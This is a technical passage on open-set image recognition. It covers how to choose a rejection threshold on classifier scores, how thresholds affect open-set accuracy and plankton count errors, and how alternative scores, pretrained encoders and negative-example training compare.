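Choosing θ to limit one error rate doesn't take the other into account. If the engineer has surrogates and a rough idea of α, the share of inputs that will come from known classes, they can instead choose θ to maximise open-set accuracy, α·CCR + (1 − α)·URR.

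Let $f_{\text{known}}(s)$ be the density of scores among known inputs that the classifier labels correctly, scaled so that its total area is the closed-set accuracy. Let $f_{\text{unknown}}(s)$ be the density of scores among unknown inputs, with total area one. CCR and FPR are then the areas to the right of θ, and

$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha \int_\theta^1 f_{\text{known}}(s)\,ds + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \int_\theta^1 f_{\text{unknown}}(s)\,ds\right)$$

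Raising θ slightly removes a thin strip from each area. The derivative is $-\alpha f_{\text{known}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha) f_{\text{unknown}}(\theta)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\alpha\, f_{\text{known}}(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\, f_{\text{unknown}}(\theta)$$

Raising the best threshold slightly loses one correct answer for every additional unknown input it rejects. Misclassified known inputs don't affect this balance, because open-set accuracy counts them as errors whether the system accepts or rejects them. The gains and losses may be equal at several thresholds or at none, so in practice the engineer computes open-set accuracy at every candidate threshold and chooses the threshold with the highest accuracy.

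The counts in the worked example give these open-set accuracies for three mixes of known and unknown inputs:

| θ | 9:1 | 1:1 | 1:9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accept everything) | 0.855 | 0.475 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | **0.876** | 0.620 | 0.364 |
| 0.7 | 0.874 | 0.730 | 0.586 |
| 0.9 | 0.831 | **0.795** | 0.759 |
| 0.99 | 0.632 | 0.760 | **0.888** |
| Reject everything | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The best listed threshold is 0.5 when nine in ten inputs are known, 0.9 when known and unknown inputs are equally common, and 0.99 when nine in ten are unknown. A wrong guess about the mix can greatly reduce accuracy. For example, a threshold of 0.5 has an accuracy of only 0.364 when nine in ten inputs are unknown. An engineer who cannot narrow down the mix might choose 0.9, which has an accuracy of at least 0.759 for all three mixes.

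At 1:9, rejecting every input scores 0.900, higher than any listed threshold. Nobody would deploy a system that does this, so the measure must give too little weight to correct labels.

Costs can express this. Let $c_{\text{rej}}$ be the cost of rejecting a known input, $c_{\text{mis}}$ the cost of giving it a wrong label, and $c_{\text{unk}}$ the cost of accepting an unknown input. Let $f_{\text{wrong}}$ be the score density of mislabelled known inputs. The threshold with the lowest expected cost satisfies

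$$\alpha\, c_{\text{rej}}\, f_{\text{known}}(\theta) = \alpha\,(c_{\text{mis}} - c_{\text{rej}})\, f_{\text{wrong}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, c_{\text{unk}}\, f_{\text{unknown}}(\theta)$$

When the three costs are equal, this condition is the same as the one for open-set accuracy. If a wrong label costs more than a rejection, the extra term raises θ, because rejecting a mislabelled input then reduces the total cost. The cost of accepting an unknown input is always multiplied by the share of unknown inputs. If that cost is nine times each of the other two, a 9:1 mix therefore has the same best threshold as a 1:1 mix with equal costs, which is 0.9 in the table.

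### Does the threshold transfer to other unknowns?

Cruz and colleagues built their evaluation around this question. *OpenAUC* had listed four conditions for a good open-set metric, one of which was that it should not depend on a threshold. Cruz and colleagues keep the other three but replace that one with a requirement that the metric yield a threshold an engineer can apply to unseen data and unseen classes. Their operational open-set accuracy is the open-set accuracy on test data at a θ chosen beforehand. They try each score in a validation set of known images and surrogate unknowns as θ, and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

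In the main experiment, the surrogates came from "hard" ImageNet classes, which look like the known classes and are close to them in meaning. The validation set paired them with 10,000 known images. A second experiment took 50,000 surrogates from "easy" classes instead, and tested on the hard ones. These are the results for the MSP on two networks, one a transformer and one convolutional:

| Unknown test images | Transformer, hard surrogates | Convolutional, hard surrogates | Transformer, easy surrogates | Convolutional, easy surrogates |
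|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.808 | 0.806 |
| NINCO (mixed objects) | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.733 |
| OpenImage-O (mixed objects) | 0.814 | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.821 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.753 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.757 |
| Textures | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.750 |
| Easy ImageNet classes | 0.740 | 0.763 | – | – |
| Hard ImageNet classes | – | – | 0.673 | 0.672 |

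Using different surrogates changed the accuracy by at most 0.014 on the six collections that both experiments used. This is encouraging, but the second experiment also used different known images for both validation and testing, so it does not isolate the effect of the surrogates. Accuracy was much lower on the hard classes, partly because the MSP separates them from the known classes less well at any threshold, so the easy surrogates are not the only cause.

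The share of unknown inputs also complicates the comparison. In most of their experiments, Cruz and colleagues set α to the share of known images in the data. The validation sets had about equal numbers of known and surrogate images, but the test with easy ImageNet classes had 10,000 known images and 50,000 unknown ones. If α followed those numbers, rejecting every image would have scored 0.833, compared with 0.740 and 0.763 for the MSP. A threshold chosen for an even mix was too lenient for a test in which five images in six were unknown. Cruz and colleagues say the quality of a predicted threshold depends mainly on how well the surrogates represent the real unknowns and on the proportion of known to unknown samples.

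*SmoothOperator* opposes the measure entirely, arguing that a surrogate set, often from another dataset, has no connection to the boundary between known and unknown classes in the subject being classified. For a classifier of bird species, the difficult unknowns are other birds. A threshold that rejects photographs of cars may be far too low to reject a warbler species outside the known classes, and the resulting accuracy then depends as much on the choice of surrogates as on the quality of the classifier.

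That is a good argument against ranking methods by a single surrogate-based score, but it does not give an engineer another way to choose θ. *SmoothOperator* instead reports CCR at a fixed FPR, which depends on the unknown test images, while a deployed system needs a threshold before any unknown inputs arrive. *SmoothOperator* also uses surrogates itself, tuning the strength of its training method with images from other fine-grained collections as validation unknowns. The more practical lesson is to look for surrogates close to the known classes. Cruz and colleagues also report that harder surrogates generally led to better performance.

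### When the goal is a count

Open-set accuracy treats each input separately, but biologists who count plankton need accurate totals. Chen and colleagues used the three plankton datasets and classifiers described earlier to test how accurate the totals are when thresholds are chosen by the usual criteria.

The researchers controlled the composition of their test data by building artificial samples of 500 images each, drawn at random with replacement. The share of unknown images was 0, 10, 20 or 40%, or the same as in the original data. Some samples kept the natural frequencies of the known groups. In others, the known groups were roughly equal, one group made up 75% of the known images, rare groups were favoured, or all the unknowns were debris. The researchers drew 20 samples for each setting and repeated the sampling with five random seeds. They set aside different unknown classes for validation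 and for testing, so the validation unknowns were surrogates for those in the test.

The system's answers for a sample give an estimated share for each known group and for "unknown". The abundance error is half the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true shares:

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1} |\hat p_i - p_i|$$

Suppose a sample is 60% copepods, 30% water fleas and 10% unknown, and the system reports 45%, 25% and 30%. The differences are 15, 5 and 20 points, and the error is half their sum, or 0.20. Chen and colleagues also total the overcounts and undercounts of known groups separately. Here the undercount is 0.20 and the overcount is zero. For any single sample, the error equals the larger of these two totals.

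The study compared several strategies, each of which picked θ on validation data from a grid of about 400 candidates. One kept 95% of known images. Another maximised the F1 score for detecting unknowns, and a third aimed to reject 95% of unknown images. (A fourth maximised the sum of known acceptance and unknown rejection.) The researchers' own strategy minimised the average abundance error over artificial validation samples. For reference, they also found the best single threshold for the test samples, which no deployed system could know. These are the abundance errors with the MSP:

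| How θ was chosen | Baltic Sea animal plankton | Baltic Sea plant-like plankton | Swiss lake plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 95% of known images | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Best unknown-detection F1 | 0.498 | 0.271 | 0.153 |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
| Lowest validation abundance error | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

On the Baltic animal plankton, photographed with a ZooScan scanner, the threshold with the best detection F1 kept only 43% of known images and gave an abundance error of 0.498. The threshold tuned to the abundance estimate kept 92% and gave an error of 0.119 (0.118 on average over the five seeds), close to the 0.116 that the best possible single threshold would have given.

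The two strict strategies failed because they rejected known plankton. With the threshold that aimed to reject 95% of unknowns, the undercount of known groups in the first dataset was 0.695 and the overcount was zero to four decimal places. A biologist reading those results would wrongly conclude that common species had collapsed. On the lake images, the same strategy did much worse than having no threshold, which gave an error of 0.199.

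A lenient threshold does better partly because errors can offset each other in a total. A rejected copepod lowers the copepod count by one, and a fibre that the system labels "copepod" raises it by one. Both images are misclassified, but the count is right. The threshold that kept 95% of known images in the first dataset had an average overcount of 0.122 and an undercount of 0.042. It was therefore slightly too lenient, and tuning moved θ up a little. The tuned threshold would be a poor choice for someone who wanted to pick out individual copepods for study.

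Tuning the threshold on the lake images only reduced the error from 0.121 to 0.120. The threshold that keeps 95% of known images was already close to the best one. Replacing the MSP with a score based on distance from the known classes reduced the error much more, to 0.091.

Even for counts, no single threshold is best. When Chen and colleagues tuned θ to a diversity index on the Baltic animal plankton, the abundance error was 0.212. Tuning it to the number of groups present gave a much stricter threshold and an error of 0.229.

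The benefit of tuning also depended on how many unknowns the samples contained. In samples with natural frequencies among the known groups, tuning lowered the error from 0.068 to 0.055 with 20% unknowns and from 0.148 to 0.110 with 40%. The first figure in each pair is the error of whichever ordinary strategy did best in that setting, so the comparison is demanding. But a single threshold used for every mix performs badly at the extremes, and one chosen for the 40% samples alone could have reached an error of 0.053.

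The results were worst where validation and test samples differed most. The validation samples with unknowns contained no debris. In test samples whose unknowns were all debris, the tuned threshold did better than the ordinary ones at 10% unknowns but worse at 20% (0.052 against 0.040) and 40% (0.043 against 0.032). The gap was wider still for samples that followed the natural composition of the data, including the share of unknowns. That share averaged 10% in validation and 71% in the test, where one unlisted organism dominated. Chen and colleagues report that the tuned thresholds did not transfer well. They recommend a rule that keeps most known images when unknowns are likely to be rare or when the validation data cannot represent real samples.

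All these samples are artificial, and all three classifiers use the same frozen image model, so the size of the errors may differ for real water samples and other networks. But the direction of the main result was the same in all three datasets, and the reason for it is general. If known inputs make up most of a sample, rejecting a large share of them adds more error to the totals than accepting a few unknowns.

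### When the classifier changes

A threshold is specific to one trained system. *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation* (Pereira, dos Santos and Najman, 2026) shows how far the best threshold can move when only the number of labels changes. The paper's system identifies the land cover at each pixel of an aerial image that records up to about 200 wavelengths of light. A person labels a few pixels of each known class, and the system spreads those labels to similar pixels. Each pixel gets a probability for each known class, and the system marks the pixel as unknown when the largest probability is below a threshold. These probabilities do not come from softmax, but the rule is otherwise the same.

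The researchers varied the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 on three scenes and measured the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and unknown pixels. The best threshold was between 0.5 and 0.6 with five labelled pixels per class, and between 0.6 and 0.7 with 10 or 15. The system produced lower probabilities when it had fewer labels, so a threshold suited to 15 labels would have rejected too many known pixels with five. At 0.4, the system accepted nearly all unknown pixels, and at 0.8 it began to reject known ones in most settings.

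Changing an earlier step, in which the system divides the image into small regions of similar pixels, had a similar effect. On one scene, with about 10,000 requested regions, a threshold of 0.5 and one of the two methods for spreading labels, the system accepted almost every unknown pixel, so the harmonic mean fell almost to zero. Raising the threshold to 0.7 brought the harmonic mean up to 55% with ten labels per class.

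Pereira and colleagues appear to have chosen their thresholds on the same scenes they used to report results, so their scores may be somewhat optimistic. The shift in the best threshold doesn't depend on how they chose them. An engineer should choose θ again after retraining the system, adding labels or changing how it prepares its inputs, even if the list of classes is the same.

### One threshold or one per class

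A single threshold rejects inputs from some known classes more often than others. It can reject 5% of known-class inputs overall but 30% of those from one class.

The alternative is a separate threshold $\theta_k$ for each label. The classifier picks its most probable class as before, and the system compares the MSP with the threshold for that class alone, so every input still gets exactly one answer. If the goal is open-set accuracy, the condition derived above then applies label by label:

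$$\alpha\, f_{\text{known},k}(\theta_k) = (1-\alpha)\, f_{\text{unknown},k}(\theta_k)$$

where the densities now cover only correctly labelled members of class k and unknown inputs that the classifier labels k. In the plankton data, a higher threshold for the "gastropod" label would reject many of the mislabelled bivalves without costing a single copepod, whereas a higher common threshold would affect every group.

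Accounting for unknowns when setting each label's threshold requires surrogate unknowns that the classifier gives the same labels as the real ones. Without bivalves or something like them in the surrogate set, an engineer would have no reason to raise the gastropod threshold. Fixing only the known-class rejection rate for each label avoids this requirement, but each label then needs enough validation examples. The validation set of Cruz and colleagues had 10,000 known images for 1,000 classes, an average of ten per class. Under the ranking argument, a label needs at least 19 examples before its threshold can reject anything at a 5% limit, and 99 at a 1% limit.

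*Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) uses per-class estimates to set a single threshold. Its score is the distance from an input to the nearest class centre divided by the average distance to the other centres, so low values mean "known". For each class, the method uses validation scores to estimate how lenient the threshold must be to keep rejections within a limit. It then applies the most lenient of these thresholds to all classes, which protects every class. (With the MSP, the equivalent is the lowest of the class thresholds.) The FPR is higher as a result, because the threshold must be lenient enough for the hardest class.

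Sharma and Mourya's numerical example also shows that small samples can undermine such a guarantee. With four classes, 30 simulated examples of each and a 1% limit, the procedure gives a threshold of 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that this value may be too strict, since 30 examples provide little information about the rarest 1% of scores. When they add a correction for sampling error, the threshold rises to 1, which accepts everything.

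The correction bounds the error at every point of the score distribution at once, so its formula requires about 18,400 examples per class for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. An engineer who needs to bound the error at only one point needs far fewer. Setting the MSP threshold at the lowest score among 299 examples of a class gives 95% confidence that the system will reject at most 1% of that class, provided the threshold applies to all members of the class, whatever label they receive. A 5% limit requires 59 examples. With less data than that, a common threshold is safer, and the engineer can still report rejection rates for the larger classes to show where it rejects some more often than others.

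### A decision procedure

1. Decide which error has a firm limit, what each error costs, and the range in which the share of unknown inputs is likely to fall. If users need totals, make the error in those totals the objective.
2. Set aside known examples that the network has not trained on. Use some to choose θ and keep the rest for a final check.
3. If there are no credible surrogates, fix the known rejection rate by ranking the validation scores. Holding out known classes can help to choose that rate, but treat the FPR as unknown.
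4. If there are credible surrogates, collect several kinds, including some that closely resemble the known classes. Choose θ by the FPR limit or the lowest expected cost, and compare the results across all the kinds and across the likely range of mixes.
5. Check that the chosen θ does better than accepting everything and rejecting everything.
6. Use one threshold for all classes unless each label has enough validation examples to support its own.
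7. Fix θ, then test it once on the remaining known examples and on outside classes that played no part in the choice. Report both error rates with their intervals.

A limit on the known rejection rate and a limit on the FPR may be incompatible. In the worked example, rejecting 5% of known inputs leaves an FPR of about 53%, and lowering the FPR to 10% means rejecting about 37% of known inputs. No θ meets both the 5% and 10% limits, so the engineer has to relax one of them or change the classifier or its score.

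## Getting a better trade-off: other scores, stronger classifiers and negative examples

Changing θ only moves the system along its current OSCR curve, so when no threshold meets both error limits, the engineer needs a different curve. In the worked example, a better curve would have a CCR above 84% at an FPR of 25%.

The trade-off curve improves only if correctly labelled known inputs rise in the ranking relative to unknown ones, or if the classifier labels more known inputs correctly. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it keeps the inputs in the same order. Computing a different score from the same network can change the ranking, and replacing or retraining the network can also change the labels.

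### Other scores from the same network

The simplest alternative to the MSP is the largest logit. Another is the energy score, which combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that a low energy means "known". Without it, a high score means "known", as with the MSP. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how the three scores are related:

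$$\max_k z_k = \ln(\text{MSP}) + E$$

The largest logit keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same MSP as logits of 2, −3 and −3, but the largest logits are 10 and 2, and the energies are 10.01 and 2.01.

Adding the level back helps if unknown inputs have lower logits overall. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommended the largest logit for this reason, citing earlier findings that unknown images produce shorter feature vectors. The largest logit did worse than the MSP in the large networks where Cruz and colleagues found longer feature vectors for unknown images. On their transformer, its AUROC was 2 to 8 points lower on all seven collections of unknown images.

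OpenMax, the method of Bendale and Boult, uses distances in feature space. For each class, it averages the features of the correctly labelled training examples and measures how far each of those examples lies from the average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. For a new input, OpenMax gives each of the highest-scoring classes a weight $\omega_k$ between 0 and 1, which falls as the input's distance from that class becomes more extreme. The other classes keep a weight of 1. The weights move part of the logits to a new "unknown" output:

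$$\hat z_k = \omega_k z_k, \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-\omega_k)\, z_k$$

Softmax over these K + 1 values gives the final probabilities. The engineer has to choose how many distances to fit and how many classes to adjust. Van den Bergh and colleagues also tuned a scaling factor for the distances. They chose to fit 750 distances per class on two of their ImageNet tests and 100 on the third.

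PostMax, which Cruz and colleagues proposed, divides the largest logit by the length of the features:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k(x)}{\lVert \varphi(x) \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \Psi(\ell(x))$$

Here Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of a generalised Pareto distribution, another extreme-value model, fitted to the values of ℓ for correctly labelled training examples. It makes ℓ easier to interpret by mapping it to a number between 0 and 1. Since Ψ never decreases, it cannot reorder inputs, though it can create ties where it is flat, so any improvement in the curve must come from the division. In a last layer without bias terms, the division cancels the length of the feature vector and leaves $\lVert W_k \rVert \cos \alpha_k$, which measures how well the features point towards the predicted class.

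*GHOST* models each feature separately for each class. From correctly labelled training examples of class k, it computes the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of feature d. For a new input with predicted class k, it adds up how many standard deviations each of the D features lies from its mean, then divides the logit by the total:

$$s(x) = \frac{z_k(x)}{\sum_{d=1}^{D} |\varphi_d(x) - \mu_{k,d}| / \sigma_{k,d}}$$

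An input with a high logit but unusual features for its predicted class gets a low score. The method has nothing to tune. It stores about 2.6 million numbers for a network with 1,280 features and 1,000 classes.

All these methods except OpenMax leave the classifier's predicted labels unchanged, so they cannot raise the right-hand end of the OSCR curve. No score can separate known and unknown inputs that have the same features. Each score has its own scale, so the engineer must choose θ again after switching scores.

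### Where the other scores do better than the MSP

Van den Bergh and colleagues compared five scores on the same networks, trained from scratch on known classes only. These are the CCRs at an FPR of 1%:

| Known and unknown classes | MSP | Largest logit | OpenMax | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 10 from CIFAR-100 | 63.8% | **72.5%** | 67.8% | 64.6% | 28.1% |
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 50 from CIFAR-100 | 54.2% | **61.1%** | 58.4% | 51.8% | 11.6% |
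| 116 dogs, 166 non-animals | 53.4% | 64.1% | 65.0% | 65.9% | **71.4%** |
| 30 hunting dogs, 55 other four-legged animals | 21.8% | 25.0% | 24.5% | **30.5%** | 30.3% |
| 151 mixed, 164 mixed | **21.4%** | 14.6% | 20.9% | 17.7% | 20.1% |

GHOST is the best score on the dogs and by far the worst on CIFAR. Its AUROC on CIFAR is slightly higher than the MSP's, so its poor result there comes from a small group of unknown images with very high scores. On the mixed classes, the MSP is best at this FPR, but PostMax is better at an FPR of 10%, with a CCR of 66.3% against 64.9%.

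PostMax looks stronger on large networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In Cruz and colleagues' main experiment, its AUROC was 3 to 7 points higher than the MSP's on all seven collections with both networks. Its accuracy at a threshold chosen in advance was also higher in every case, although with the transformer the difference on one collection was only 0.740 to 0.739.

The result changed when they chose the threshold with easy surrogates and tested it on the hard ImageNet classes. PostMax then scored 0.634 on the transformer, against 0.673 for the MSP, and 0.647 on the convolutional network, against 0.672. PostMax still had the higher AUROC, 0.77 against 0.73 on the transformer, so its lower scores seem to come from the threshold rather than the ranking. A likely explanation is that PostMax separates easy surrogates so well that a lenient threshold is best for them, and that threshold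 then accepts too many images from the hard classes. An engineer who adopts a better score therefore has even more reason to look for difficult surrogates.

*GHOST* reports a figure that is close to what an engineer needs, the FPR at which CCR is still 95% of closed-set accuracy. Lower is better. Each cell gives GHOST first and the MSP second:

| Unknown images | MAE-H | ConvNeXtV2-H | Swin-T | DenseNet-121 |
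|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ImageNet classes | 48% / 53% | 49% / 53% | 57% / 53% | 59% / 54% |
| Hard ImageNet classes | 53% / 64% | 55% / 64% | 63% / 67% | 71% / 68% |
| NINCO (mixed objects) | 35% / 51% | 37% / 51% | 49% / 50% | 55% / 53% |
| OpenImage-O (mixed objects) | 17% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 31% / 39% | 35% / 41% |

GHOST wins all eight comparisons on the two large networks, MAE-H and ConvNeXtV2-H, but only four of eight on the two smaller ones. It assumes that each feature follows a bell curve within a class, and its developers suggest testing this before use. The test rejected the assumption for 8.3% of the distributions in DenseNet-121 and about 3% in the large networks, which fits GHOST's better results on the large networks. But it rejected only 0.6% in Swin-T, where GHOST's advantage was also small, so passing the test does not guarantee a large gain.

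GHOST also spreads the loss of correct answers more evenly across the known classes on all four networks. With MAE-H, OpenImage-O and an FPR of 10%, the standard deviation of CCR between classes was 17% of the average for GHOST and 38% for the MSP.

Among closely related classes, the best score depends on how similar the unknowns are to the known classes. *SmoothOperator* applied several scores to networks for birds, aircraft and cars, trained in four different ways. On easy (less similar) unknowns, PostMax or the largest logit had the largest area under the OSCR curve in 11 of 12 cases. On hard unknowns, the MSP was best in 9 of 12. For one aircraft network, PostMax scored 78.8 to the MSP's 77.4 on easy unknowns, but 69.9 to the MSP's 72.1 on hard ones. An aircraft variant that closely resembles the known ones may produce normal-looking features, in which case the best remaining clue is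 that the network splits its probability between two known variants.

The MSP also had the best AUROC on all three plankton datasets. A newer score is easy to try because it doesn't require retraining the network, but these results don't justify adopting one without testing it at the FPR the application requires.

### Is a good closed-set classifier enough?

Better known-class accuracy directly raises the right-hand end of the OSCR curve. Vaze and colleagues argued that it also improves how well the classifier separates known from unknown inputs. They trained a small network in three ways on the usual small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between known-class accuracy and AUROC. Part of this correlation must come from the benchmarks, because a hard set of photographs can lower both numbers.

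Their ImageNet results avoid that problem, since every network had the same known and unknown classes. Across networks of different designs, the correlation was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones. Within a single family, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

They also improved the training directly, with more epochs, stronger random changes to the training images, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing. Label smoothing gives the correct class a target slightly below 1 and shares the rest among all classes. The table shows AUROCs, in percent, for the MSP as earlier work had reported it, for the MSP after better training, and for the largest logit of the better networks:

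| Benchmark | MSP, earlier training | MSP, better training | Largest logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unknown | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR, 10 unknown | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR, 50 unknown | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 known and 180 unknown | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 |

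The average gain from the first column to the last is 15.6 points. Better training accounts for 13.9 of them and the change of score for 1.7. When Vaze and colleagues gave a leading specialised method the same training improvements, its average AUROC was within 0.03 points of the average for the largest logit. Much of the apparent progress in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing well-trained new methods with a badly trained baseline.

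Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They note that with unlimited data, standard training leads to calibrated probabilities, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They argue that more accurate networks should be closer to calibrated, so their low probabilities should be better signs of an unknown class. But calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes, so it doesn't guarantee anything about inputs from unknown ones.

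Later results support the practical advice more than the claim that nothing else is needed. In five of six tests with the MSP, the four training methods in *SmoothOperator* rank the same by closed-set accuracy as by area under the OSCR curve. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the area depends partly on accuracy. The accuracy and AUROC rankings match in two tests, and in the other four only the two least accurate methods swap places. The paper's refinement varies the strength of label smoothing from image to image, smoothing less where a competing class is close. It changed the area under the OSCR curve by less than 2% in 23 of 24 comparisons with the MSP.

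In the results of *GHOST*, a plain MSP threshold worked better with a stronger network. DenseNet-121 was the least accurate of the four networks tested, by at least seven points. Replacing it with MAE-H raised the AUROC on the hard ImageNet classes from 0.71 to 0.75, and the area under the OSCR curve from 0.60 to 0.69. The OSCR area, which also depends on correct labels, rose more.

A change can also greatly improve the rejection of unknowns while barely affecting accuracy. On the CIFAR test with 50 unknown classes, van den Bergh and colleagues compared a network trained only on known classes with one also trained on negative examples. Adding negative examples raised closed-set accuracy only from 97.1% to 97.7%, but raised CCR at 1% FPR from 54.2% to 83.8%. Similarly, PostMax and GHOST often improve the ranking without changing any labels.

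For networks trained only on known classes, the gains from better training and a better score are largely additive. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared ordinary training with ARPL, a method that learns a point for each class to represent everything outside it. On the dog test, switching from the MSP to GHOST raised the area under the OSCR curve by 1.5 points with both methods, from 75.6 to 77.1 with ordinary training and from 76.4 to 77.9 with ARPL.

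### Pretrained encoders and what they have already seen

Many engineers now start from an encoder, a network that somebody else trained on a large collection to turn images into features, and train only a small classifier on top. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, tested three encoders this way. They used six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown, kept the encoders fixed and trained a single linear layer. The last column shows how many known images the system rejects when its threshold rejects 95% of the unknown ones:

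| Encoder | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | Known images rejected, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 87% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.66 | 0.71 | 85% |
| CLIP | 0.84 | 0.87 | 40% |

CLIP, which learned by matching images with their captions, did far better than the other encoders. The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice between these two scores. Scores based on distance in feature space also depended heavily on the encoder. The average distance to the five nearest training images gave an AUROC of 0.88 with CLIP but only 0.53 with ResNet-50, which is close to guessing.

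A large pretrained encoder is not always the best choice. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on only six CIFAR-10 classes and got an average AUROC of 0.90 with the MSP, higher than the 0.84 Bhatti and colleagues got with CLIP. The comparison is rough because Vaze and colleagues averaged over five ways of dividing the classes, while Bhatti and colleagues used one. The images are also very small for these encoders, which were not adjusted to them.

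Pretraining can also undermine the test, because classes withheld from the linear layer may have been in the encoder's training data. Bhatti and colleagues used frogs, horses, ships and trucks as their four unknown classes. ResNet-50 had trained on ImageNet, which includes several kinds of frog, ship and truck, and CLIP's captioned images almost certainly show all four classes. This problem probably affects all three encoders, so it does not explain CLIP's lead, but it makes the results a poor guide to performance on classes absent from the encoders' training data.

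In ImageNet tests by Vaze and colleagues, a vision transformer rejected unknown classes better than its accuracy would predict, but its pretraining data, a larger version of ImageNet, contained those classes. For their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they avoided ImageNet and pretrained on Places, a dataset of scene images.

The choice of pretraining matters even without such overlap. On birds, Vaze and colleagues' network reached a closed-set accuracy of 86.2% and an area under the OSCR curve of 0.80 against easy unknowns, with the largest logit as the score. Five years later, the best baseline in *SmoothOperator* reached 77.1% and 0.68 with the same score. Both networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on Places, but the first was pretrained without labels and the second with scene labels. Other training settings also differed, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

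Earlier exposure can make a result invalid, depending on the intended use. If the unknown inputs will be everyday objects, an encoder that has seen such objects has a real advantage, and the test should include that advantage. If they will be undescribed species or products not yet designed, the test needs classes that were missing from pretraining. An engineer who cannot find out what an encoder was trained on can use images made after its release or images from a source that was never public.

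### Training with negative examples

Training on negative examples is the most direct way to teach a network what to reject. The oldest approach adds one output for "other" and trains it on all the negatives, as if they were one more class. The system can keep the same rejection rule by ignoring the extra output and thresholding the largest probability among the K known classes. All K + 1 probabilities sum to one, so when the probability for "other" is high, the rest must be low. The largest known-class probability can therefore be close to zero, whereas without the extra output it is always at least 1/K.

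The entropic open-set loss of Dhamija and colleagues keeps K outputs and trains the network to be undecided about negatives. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a known example with label y it is the usual $-\ln p_y(x)$, and for a negative example it is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x)$$

This loss is lowest when every known class has a probability of 1/K. For the fox with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the loss is 1.68, and equal probabilities would reduce it to 1.10. Outlier exposure, a method from work on out-of-distribution detection, adds essentially the same term with an adjustable weight, often 0.5 for images.

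Objectosphere also controls the length of the features. Van den Bergh and colleagues used a version that adds a penalty of $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$ for negatives and $\max(0,\ \xi - \lVert\varphi\rVert^2)$ for known examples, each multiplied by a small weight. This pushes the features of negatives towards zero and those of known examples towards a squared length of at least ξ. The entropic loss has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because short features are an easy way to make all the logits nearly equal.

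Some methods create artificial negatives when no real ones are available, by generating images or by mixing the features of two known classes. Vaze and colleagues found that one method that trains on generated images did worse than the plain MSP on TinyImageNet after the same improvements in training, with an AUROC of 62.6 compared with 82.7.

### Gains on small tests and magnitude collapse on large ones

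Van den Bergh and colleagues trained some networks on known classes alone and others with real negatives, which they used in three different ways. They then combined each network with every score. For the CIFAR tests, they drew the negatives from CIFAR-100 classes that served as neither known nor unknown classes. The ImageNet tests, which Palechor and colleagues named P1, P2 and P3, come with their own negatives. In P1, the known classes are dogs and the negatives are other four-legged animals. In P2, the known classes are hunting dogs and the negatives are other breeds. In P3, the known classes are mixed and the negatives come from the same broad categories.

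The table gives CCR at 1% FPR, measured on unknown classes that the networks had not trained on:

| Test | Score | Known classes only | Extra class | Outlier exposure | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 50 unknown | MSP | 54.2% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR, 50 unknown | PostMax | 51.8% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| P1 (dogs) | MSP | 53.4% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| P1 (dogs) | PostMax | 65.9% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 70.7% |
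| P2 (hunting dogs) | MSP | 21.8% | 25.8% | 20.9% | 25.1% |
| P2 (hunting dogs) | PostMax | 30.5% | 34.5% | 24.5% | 27.9% |
| P3 (mixed) | MSP | 21.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| P3 (mixed) | PostMax | 17.7% | 23.5% | 12.7% | 11.4% |

On CIFAR, all three methods improve results by about 30 points with the MSP. The gains are smaller on P1. On P2 and P3, outlier exposure and objectosphere give mixed results with the MSP and do clearly worse than known-only training with PostMax, while the extra class improves on known-only training in every row.

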